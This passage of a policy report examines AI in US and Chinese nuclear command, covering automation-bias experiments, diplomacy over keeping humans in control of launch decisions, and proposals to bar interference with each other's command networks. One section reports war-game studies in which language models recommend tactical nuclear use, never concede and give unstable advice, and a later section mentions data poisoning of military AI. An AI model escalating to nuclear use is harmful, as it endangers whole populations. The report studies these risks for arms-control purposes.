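
Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies, supports Sun's warning that human control may shrink to formal approval. People with this bias may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats this over-reliance as a more serious risk than the technology itself. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

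The most recent experiment with military subjects is mildly reassuring. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Each cadet did a target-identification task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public, similar in age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust the machine when it was wrong, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). They also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

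Training may explain the difference, though the experiment could not prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and they earned a little course credit. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also more likely than the public to check the tool's confidence indicators. This habit is sensible with a well-designed tool, but it would make things worse with a display like the one in the false-alarm example.

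The earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), was much larger, surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

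Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people trust it more than knowing nothing or knowing a lot. The probability of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 19% among the people least familiar with AI, 29% among the moderately familiar and 22% among the most familiar. People also deferred more when the task was harder, and less when they had done well when practising.

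These percentages do not measure mistakes directly, because a participant who changed a wrong answer on good advice counts the same as one who changed a right answer on bad advice. Identifying aircraft in a survey also differs greatly from nuclear warning. The participants saw ten aircraft in a few minutes and did not believe that millions of people might die, whereas an early-warning officer may work years of uneventful shifts before one serious alarm.

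Accidents have involved both too much trust in automated systems and too little. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defense system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. A rule telling officers to distrust automated systems could have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would have been the wrong guidance for the crew of the *Vincennes*.

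In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied Army and Navy air defense as well as accidents with cars and airliners, and concluded that automation bias can lead even otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Reliable machines may make this worse, since earlier research found that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of early warning, a system that has performed perfectly for years could leave its operators poorly prepared for its first serious mistake.

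A leader can depend on AI without using it directly. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian lists reliance on organizations and staff who use AI as one source of strategic misjudgment. For example, a president briefed by a general may not know that the general's staff took their estimate from a model.

### Language models in simulated crises

The tests on aircraft concern assessing evidence. Experiments with language models, the technology behind chatbots, are more relevant to advice because these models can write options and recommend one.

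AI Frontiers cited a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), for its 95% figure. Kenneth Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from about 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also had a small chance of replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized act, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew about it.

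At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

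GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed to the difference in results. The result is still worrying, because a leader who receives a missile warning always has to decide by a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues used a different method and got a much lower rate of nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for a recommendation from a fixed list. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order, collecting about 380,000 responses in all. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of the escalation responses, but recommended threatening to use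 them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from counting different things. Payne counted games, and an average game had about 16 turns, or more than 30 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' designs, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent who kept escalating, while the models in the other study answered single questions. Neither figure estimates how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war.

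Jensen and colleagues' more useful finding is that the advice was unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A president who received one of those answers could not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The models also chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea, compared with about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

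Language can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. A follow-up kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. Launch recommendations fell from 93% with English reasoning to 37% with Japanese. But five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

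The launch rates themselves mean little, because the opponent in Touchent's game had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, the prompt never mentioned civilians, and launching guaranteed victory. But the effect of language could matter for the United States and China, whose advisory systems might well reason in different languages. None of these three studies tested the models in Chinese.

Simulations also cannot show what a leader would do with the advice, because no president or general was there to question the model, ask for other options or ignore it. The researchers tested general-purpose models, most of which now have newer versions, and a military would add its own data, instructions and safeguards. There are no real nuclear wars to check the results against, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. In an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options,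 which their paper reviews, models could be more aggressive than the national security experts they were compared with. The experiments do show that a model's recommendation can change with the deadline, the language or simply another run, which is reason enough not to rely heavily on a single recommendation.

### Red lines for particular systems

Su and colleagues at SIPRI propose limits in two tiers. All nuclear-armed states would first make a general commitment to human control of nuclear decisions. They would then identify the nuclear systems in which advanced AI worries them most, tell one another which systems these are, and agree on technical red lines for each. National rules would cover related systems, such as missile defenses and the satellites and underwater sensors that track a rival's forces.

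The case for setting limits system by system is that AI is too broad and changes too quickly for one rule. A limit based on a model's technical characteristics could soon be out of date, and a principle written for command networks may not suit early-warning satellites or missiles. But this approach would be hard for Washington and Beijing to accept because they would have to discuss systems they keep secret.

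Neither Sun nor the SIPRI researchers specify what the red lines should be. Saltini and Pan offer a rough scale of risk, from low-stakes uses, such as making communications more efficient, to high-stakes ones, such as formulating strike recommendations. The evidence on false alarms and unstable advice suggests putting the strictest limits at the high-stakes end. Engineers can use many real launches and real clouds to test whether software distinguishes a rocket from sunlight on clouds, but nobody can run a similar test on advice about whether to start a nuclear war. AI could also help with assessment, which falls between detection and advice, provided that officers can still examine the underlying data and have the authority to reject its conclusion.

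The risk a government will accept also depends on how secure its nuclear forces are. Horowitz (2026) argues that states that are more confident they could retaliate after a first strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Su and colleagues note that AI could help conventional forces find and target mobile nuclear missile launchers. Together, these points suggest that red lines inside NC3 may not be enough. If American AI made Chinese launchers easier to find, Beijing would have a stronger reason to automate its warning system, regardless of what the experts recommended.

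### Capping the probability of an accidental launch

Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each country could then use as much AI as it liked, or none, as long as the whole system stayed below that limit.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. From the 1970s they increasingly estimated these probabilities, and by 1986 they had a target that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Regulators explain the approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but who can use either a rip cord or an automatic device to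 open it.

To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that begins with a fault and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system hallucinates an attack, meaning it reports threat data with no basis in reality. A backup system might correct the error. If it doesn't, officers might catch the error by checking the original sensor data. If they also miss it, the false report becomes the basis for a strike recommendation.

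Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hallucination of this kind happens once a year, the backup misses 1 in 1,000, the officers miss 1 in 100 of those, and the leader orders a launch in 1 of every 100 cases that remain. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, which is the proposed limit. If the officers come to trust the machine and miss 1 error in 4, the risk rises to 1 in 400,000 per year, or 25 times the limit, even though the software is the same and a human is still in the loop.

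The proposal's main strength is that it makes governments ask how well the human check works, whereas a simple promise of human control lets them assume that it does. But the result is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it, and the estimates for human behavior are the least certain. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods have difficulty accounting for human and organizational failures. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but the same false data could mislead both the backup and the officers.

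No one could confirm the final figure from experience either. Regulators can draw on thousands of years of combined reactor operation, but a launch risk of 1 in 10,000,000 per year is far too small to observe. Each government would rely on the other's estimates about secret systems. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, looks more practical. Even if a military could not calculate the absolute risk of war, it could test its warning system with and without a new AI component on the same simulated attacks and false alarms.

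Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may decide that even 1 in 10,000,000 is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. A cap on accidents would also fail to cover one of the dangers of AI advice. If a model's output convinced a leader that the other side was about to attack, and the leader deliberately struck first, no sensor would have failed and the launch would not be an accident in the usual sense.

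## How the two governments responded to the launch pledge

The launch pledge is much simpler than a cap on accidental launches. It fits in one sentence, and neither government has to measure or reveal anything to make it. Yet they failed to agree on it in 2023, and an American official said in June 2024 that China disagreed with it. Xi accepted only a narrow version in November 2024. Chinese officials have said little in public about their reasons, so most explanations come from American officials and outside analysts.

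### The ban that never came

On 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited unidentified sources as saying that the two presidents were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

The word "ban" surprised specialists, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*. Neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding restriction on military AI, and American law arguably prevents a president from accepting one without Congress. Matt Murray, an American diplomat who briefed reporters before the summit, did not expect any agreement on AI. A non-binding statement about nuclear command seemed more likely. Joe Wang, a former State Department and White House official, thought "even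 the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons.

The summit did not produce even that. Biden announced that experts from both countries would meet to discuss the risks and safety of AI, but he did not mention nuclear weapons in connection with those talks. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a *New York Times* report that the two sides had set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, and that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would instead keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. Because the newspaper's sources were anonymous, it is hard to tell whether Beijing backed away from a promise or had never been close to making one.

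The United States had included the same commitment to human control of nuclear weapons when it launched its non-binding Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but had since removed it. On 13 November, two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a UN audience that many countries had welcomed the commitment, but that the United States did not want it to become "a stumbling block for States to endorse" the rest of the declaration.

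Jenkins did not name the countries that had objected. Their resistance is a reason not to read too much into China's, since American officials were asking their main rival for a promise that they could not get from every country they hoped would sign the US declaration. By then, forty-five countries besides the United States had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

### What happened in Geneva

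In spring 2024, American officials tried again to get China and Russia to match the US statement on human control of nuclear weapons. On 2 May, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called such control "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). But when reporters asked on 13 May whether nuclear command would be a priority at the coming talks with China, an American spokesperson would not confirm that it would.

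The delegations met in Geneva the next day to begin an official dialogue on AI. According to the American summary, they discussed each country's approach to AI safety, and the United States raised concerns about Chinese "misuse" of the technology. The Chinese delegation criticized American restrictions on exports of the computer hardware needed for AI research. Both complaints competed with the nuclear question for the delegations' attention.

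On 24 June, Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the White House National Security Council, was asked about the Geneva talks at a conference in Washington. He said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that every country should agree to this. The Washington Times (2024) reported that China did not agree and that, at the Geneva talks, Chinese officials had rejected limits on AI in their nuclear forces.

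The newspaper's report of Chhabra's remarks is the clearest public evidence of a Chinese refusal, but it is weaker than it looks because it quotes him on the American position and only paraphrases him on China's. The Chinese delegates might have rejected human control as a principle, objected to a particular wording, or refused to discuss their nuclear forces at all. Any of these would have disappointed the Americans, but only the first would mean that Beijing wanted to keep the option of letting a machine launch its missiles.

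The wording could well have been the problem. The United States wanted China to commit to keeping humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. Those actions could include assessing a warning or passing on an order. Chhabra's phrase "getting near" a launch decision is broader and could rule out software that summarizes intelligence for a president.

### The Lima statement

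Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chhabra had said that China rejected a similar pledge in June, and neither government has explained what changed.

The request may have changed while China's position stayed nearly the same. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it or carry it out. A government unwilling to discuss its radars, software or communications could therefore still accept it.

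The form was also different. Endorsing the Political Declaration would have meant signing a document that the United States had written and was promoting around the world. In Lima, the two presidents affirmed a principle together, as equals, and China did not have to join anything. Sullivan and Wang had also had a year to work on the subject, which may have helped.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams reported their common understanding about seven months before the presidents met in Lima. But the United States had made its own promise in 2022 and had wanted a Chinese one since at least 2023, so the presidents did not necessarily take the idea from the experts. The order of events doesn't show whether the experts helped Chinese officials get used to the idea or were simply discussing something both governments were already considering.

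Biden had only two months left in office, so the statement's future depended on his successor, Donald Trump, who had taken no part in it. Trump's administration kept the American commitment, joining Britain and France in October 2025 in restating the broader commitment the three countries had made in 2022.

### Why Beijing hesitated

Analysts most often cite distrust of the country making the proposal as the explanation. Lawfare suggests that "reactive devaluation", the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, may have played a part. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control, so it would have given up nothing new in return for China's promise. An American negotiator might think this made the deal easy, but a Chinese negotiator could wonder why Washington was so keen on it.

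Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI. He said China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged and too vague. Chinese officials voice similar suspicion in related debates. In October 2025, China's ambassador Shen Jian told a UN committee that cybersecurity had become "a new tool for certain country to suppress others" (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*). He was not talking about the launch pledge, so applying his complaint to it is an inference. Distrust fits the record fairly well, though, because China stayed out of the American declaration and then accepted a similar principle in a joint statement.

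China's leaders care more about a nuclear promise of their own, known as no first use. China promises never to use nuclear weapons unless someone else uses them first, and it wants other countries to promise the same. In an article for a French newspaper in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, Xi repeated that nuclear weapons must not be used. That month Jenkins told senators that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal on no first use, but that other parts of the US government would have to consider it. She also questioned how the policy fitted with China's nuclear buildup.

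From Beijing's point of view, the Americans were pressing for a small restraint while leaving a much larger one, no first use of nuclear weapons, unanswered. Under no first use, neither country would start a nuclear war, whether a human or a machine made the decision, while the launch pledge still allows a human to start one. Chinese officials have said openly that no first use is their priority, but it is an inference that this delayed the launch pledge. The United States had not accepted no first use by November 2024, when Xi endorsed human control, so the two issues could at least be separated.

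Another possible explanation is that China feared scrutiny, though this is an inference from what American officials said about its wider reluctance to discuss its nuclear forces. At the conference where Chhabra spoke, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China avoided any discussion suggesting that it might limit the growth of its arsenal. At the time, the Pentagon expected that arsenal to grow from about 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030. At a meeting in November 2023, American officials had proposed three other measures: mutual notification of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. By the following May, Jenkins said, China had given no substantive response and had declined a second meeting.

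That silence suggests that China was avoiding nuclear talks in general, not just talks about AI. But Campbell also said that China might be willing to discuss other nuclear issues, including AI, and that both countries understood some of the challenges AI posed for military command. Signing a one-sentence pledge on human control would not reveal how many warheads China has, but negotiating its meaning could be more awkward, because American diplomats might ask who assesses warnings in China and how orders reach the missiles. Worry about secrecy therefore explains a reluctance to hold detailed talks better than it explains a refusal to sign the pledge.

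China may also have wanted to keep its options open. Chinese military writers have warned that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces, according to The Washington Times. That worry could make Beijing more eager to automate its own warning system. This is speculation, and the worry would be a reason to resist limits on AI in early warning, which the Lima sentence does not impose.

Taiwan is the only obstacle that Beijing has publicly tied to arms control. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation and blamed American arms sales to the island. But the ministry did not cite those sales as a reason for rejecting human control. The suspension also came after the failure at Woodside and the Geneva meeting, and Xi endorsed the launch pledge four months later. Taiwan could easily disrupt future negotiations, but it does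 not explain this refusal very well.

Lawfare also offers a more mundane explanation. The two governments seem to have had few direct conversations about military AI before November 2023, and even a non-binding agreement on its use in nuclear command was ambitious for a first attempt. An official who first hears a proposal shortly before a summit has good reason to refuse or stay silent until colleagues in the military and the foreign ministry have studied it.

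Poor preparation is probably the best explanation for the failure at Woodside. It is less convincing for June 2024, when the Americans had been raising the subject for months. By then, distrust of an American initiative and the breadth of what the Americans wanted seem likelier obstacles. These are outsiders' judgments, and Chinese officials could have had reasons that none of these analysts considered.

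### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 both governments had a chance to support human control in a much larger forum, when the UN General Assembly considered a resolution drafted by Mexico on AI in nuclear command. The United States voted against it and China abstained. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

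In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states noted what the United States and China had affirmed about launch decisions in Lima in 2024, but went well beyond it. They demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming this control, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. The resolution is not legally binding, and a government could oppose it and still keep a promise about launch decisions.

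The United States, Britain and France jointly gave their reasons for voting against the resolution in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They objected that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but they also repeated their 2022 commitment to human control, which was close to the resolution's central demand.

Countries with no nuclear weapons had the same complaint, which suggests it was more than an excuse. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia voted in favor but thought the text should have said more about what AI could contribute. Switzerland also voted in favor but said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It abstained on one paragraph because the paragraph seemed to confuse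 ordinary digital risks, such as intrusion and malfunction, with dangers specific to AI. The complaint was reasonable, but it may not have justified a vote against the whole resolution, since Australia and Switzerland did not think it did.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote with Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI. The evidence for this connection is stronger for a second resolution, on military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. But Britain and France voted with the United States on the nuclear resolution and gave the same reasons, although neither opposed the broader text. The nuclear vote therefore seems to reflect the three countries' position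 as nuclear powers at least as much as Trump's AI policy.

Russia's objections were more basic. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the initiative was premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Russia also thought that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions. The objection about definitions is fair, and it also applies to the Lima statement.

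China's reasons are less clear. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes them as similar to those of the other nuclear powers but does not quote them. China may have objected to the call for openness in Mexico's text, which urged nuclear-armed states to publish their policies. A day before the committee vote, China's delegate had criticized the language on "nuclear transparency" in a separate Japanese resolution. China may also have objected to the forum. Zhao had observed in 2023 that China was hesitant to give the General Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI. It preferred expert talks in Geneva, where every country has a veto. Abstaining allowed China to avoid endorsing either the call for openness or the forum without voting against a principle that Xi had accepted.

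Supporters of the resolution were unimpressed. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in search of agreement, and that the nuclear powers had still not supported it. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

In February 2026, both governments also declined to join the declaration of the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, instead explained China's own concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence".

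The two governments made more progress in direct talks, agreeing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. In July Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, but Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) does not report him saying what the consensus contained. After a state visit in September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful in a crisis, but it does not commit either country to human control.

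China's public response to the September visit was vaguer. Reporters asked the foreign ministry why the American account referred to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. A spokesperson replied that China respected the choice of term, and that the presidents had discussed AI in depth and could seek consensus as the technology developed. The reply, as reported in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), did not mention the dialogue or the channel.

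Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways in that interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in any military decisions that "SI" (super intelligence) makes, and it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the second, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

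No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said only that they should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The accounts do not contradict one another, but they describe different commitments:

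| Account | What it covers | Role for humans | In a written statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control | Yes |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, first version | Any military decision that "SI" makes | Involvement, with no autonomy in "major" actions | No |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, second version | Launching a "major" military operation | Involvement | No |
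| China on Shenzhen | AI in general | Control | Yes |

Bessent's versions cover far more than nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. In that sense, the Shenzhen understanding includes the launch pledge and extends it to conventional war. But "involvement" is weaker than "control", since it could include an officer who only watches the software work. "Major" is also vague, since it would cover an invasion but might not cover a single drone firing on a patrol aircraft.

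The American wording is also ambiguous. AsiaOne treats "super intelligence" as the administration's name for AI of all kinds, but read literally, the phrase could cover only systems more capable than any human. A lawyer for either government could use the literal reading to argue that most of the targeting and surveillance software armies use today is excluded.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear who would be responsible for it. The only detailed account came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who defended American restrictions on chip exports in the same interview. He insisted that technological competition would not affect the agreement. Chinese officials may disagree, since their delegation raised export restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI, and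 the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

The Lima sentence is still the most precise commitment on human control that both governments have put on record. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's version in writing or drop it.

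## Leaving each other's early-warning and nuclear command systems alone

A pledge not to interfere with the other side's early-warning and nuclear command systems would be a much bigger commitment than the launch pledge, which limits only what a government does with its own nuclear weapons. Both militaries expect to attack enemy command networks early in a war, and each country accuses the other of hacking in peacetime. Neither government has made a non-interference pledge. In a 2021 study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, the Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea, but most of the Americans thought it unwise or unworkable.

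### What each version would forbid

Proposals to leave NC3 alone differ in what they would ban. A ban on physical attack would protect command posts, radars and satellites from missiles and sabotage, but hackers could still shut them down. A ban on cyber intrusion, which Levite and colleagues concentrated on, would prohibit all hacking into these systems, even just to spy. Each country could still spy on the other's nuclear forces in other ways, such as with satellites or human agents, and the ban would not cover physical attacks such as bombing a radar.

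A ban on disruptive cyber operations is less restrictive, because it would let hackers break into an early-warning network and copy its data as long as they did not change, delete or block anything.

Colin Kahl proposes a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Read literally, the pledge would still allow human hackers to interfere with NC3 without AI. Kahl's short description in Brookings does not define "interfere", so it is unclear whether spying alone counts, or whether a person may exploit a flaw that an AI model has found.

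In May 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries explore commitments not to attack the AI systems inside each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These commitments would rule out hacking the systems and data poisoning, which means feeding a system false data so that it reaches wrong conclusions.

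| Pledge | Missile strike on a command post | Hacking that disrupts | Hacking that only spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical attack | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| No cyber intrusion | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No disruptive cyber operation | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Kahl: no interference using AI | Allowed, unless AI plays a part | Forbidden only if it uses AI | Unclear |
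| Jiang: no attack on AI inside NC3 | Unclear | Forbidden against AI systems | Unclear |

Qi Haotian of Peking University suggested agreements that would prohibit attacks on nuclear command and surveillance systems, without distinguishing between physical attacks and cyberattacks. The suggestion appeared in Kim (2021), *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a collection of American and Chinese essays from the US Institute of Peace. Qi listed it among long-term steps that were not feasible at the time.

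### How spying can look like the start of an attack

Spies and attackers need the same access. A hacker has to explore a system from the inside before disabling it, and a veteran whom Levite and colleagues quote summed up the result as "when you are in, you are in". A crisis could then develop in four steps:

1. Engineers discover an intruder in a network that carries missile warnings or launch orders.
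2. They cannot quickly tell what the intruder wants. It may be copying data, preparing to disable the network in a war, or already altering what officers see on their screens.
3. Leaders begin to fear that their orders will not get through, or that the enemy will destroy their weapons before they can retaliate.
4. To protect their ability to retaliate, they disperse mobile missiles, raise the readiness of their forces, or authorize local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital.

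The engineers may not know who the intruder is either. Russian hackers have hijacked Iranian hackers' tools to break into targets in at least 35 countries, and Russian hackers planted forged evidence pointing to North Korea in an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. A third country could try the same kind of deception to set Washington and Beijing against each other.

Suppose the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan but have not started fighting. This invented case uses the conditions that worried Levite and colleagues. American officials want to know whether China is preparing its nuclear missiles, so they approve a cyber operation against a communications network of the People's Liberation Army Rocket Force. The hackers are ordered to read data without changing anything. To the officials, this looks like a sensible precaution. It might even calm the crisis by showing that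 China has not moved any warheads.

Chinese engineers find the intrusion. They know that the United States has used cyber operations against North Korean missiles before launch and that it has far more nuclear weapons than China. They also believe American hackers are better than their own, so they may wonder what else they have missed. Their commanders shut down part of the network and send mobile launchers out of their bases. Someone proposes fitting warheads to the missiles now, while orders can still get through.

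In Washington, officials stop receiving intelligence, and satellites show launchers on the move. Officials would expect both if China were about to attack. Governments keep cyber operations and nuclear planning in separate, secretive offices, so the analysts studying the satellite images may not know that an American operation has just failed. Some advisers now want to strike the launchers before they disappear into the countryside.

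A ban on intrusion would have prevented this if the Americans had complied with it, but a ban on disruptive operations would not have, because they disrupted nothing.

Chinese intrusions into American NC3 are also dangerous. Chinese experts told American experts that China has too few weapons to disarm the United States, and they assumed that American officials knew this. Chinese hackers might therefore think that looking inside American NC3 is fairly harmless. American officials could see it as a grave threat, and the United States has said it would consider any means at its disposal in response to cyber aggression.

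Lyu Jinghua, a retired Chinese colonel who worked on the Carnegie study, traced part of the problem to professional habits. In Kim, Lyu explained that nuclear specialists feel secure when nobody attacks and everyone sends clear signals, whereas cyber specialists feel secure when they are constantly searching inside their adversaries' networks for threats. An intrusion that seems routine to the person who carries it out can therefore alarm the person who finds it.

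This argument is about what might happen. Adam Segal, an American cyber specialist who contributed to the same collection, pointed out that a growing body of research questions whether cyber operations tend to escalate. They usually do less visible damage than bombs, and secrecy can spare leaders from public pressure to respond. Nuclear command may well be an exception because leaders worry about losing everything at once, but the argument rests on that difference, not on a record of near misses between the two countries.

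### Nuclear and conventional forces on the same networks

A military that meant to keep a non-interference pledge might still break it by accident, because many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap called entanglement. China's Rocket Force is widely believed to operate both kinds of missile, and it may use one command system for both. An American attack meant to stop conventional missiles from hitting an air base on Guam could therefore also cut Beijing off from its nuclear missiles. Some of China's over-the-horizon radars, which can detect objects beyond the curve of the Earth, may also serve both nuclear and conventional operations.

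The United States has similar problems. Its satellites provide communications and early warning for both conventional and nuclear forces. The Pentagon is also linking sensors and communications across all the armed services through a project called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which defense officials have said will be "intertwined" with NC3. Chinese hackers trying to slow down American ships and aircraft could end up inside a network that American officials regard as part of their nuclear deterrent.

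Jiang argues that commercial satellite internet services such as Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, have merged space and cyberspace, so an attack on a satellite or ground station could compromise nuclear command. An attack on an ordinary power grid could also do so, since command posts need electricity.

Some of this entanglement is deliberate. American experts have long worried about China's practice of basing nuclear and conventional missiles together, while Chinese experts value the uncertainty because it makes an attacker hesitate. A government that thinks this way has little reason to separate its systems for the sake of a pledge. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua fellow, considers separation impractical and possibly counterproductive, because so many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. He would rather improve each side's ability to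 judge in real time what the other is doing.

### What AI adds

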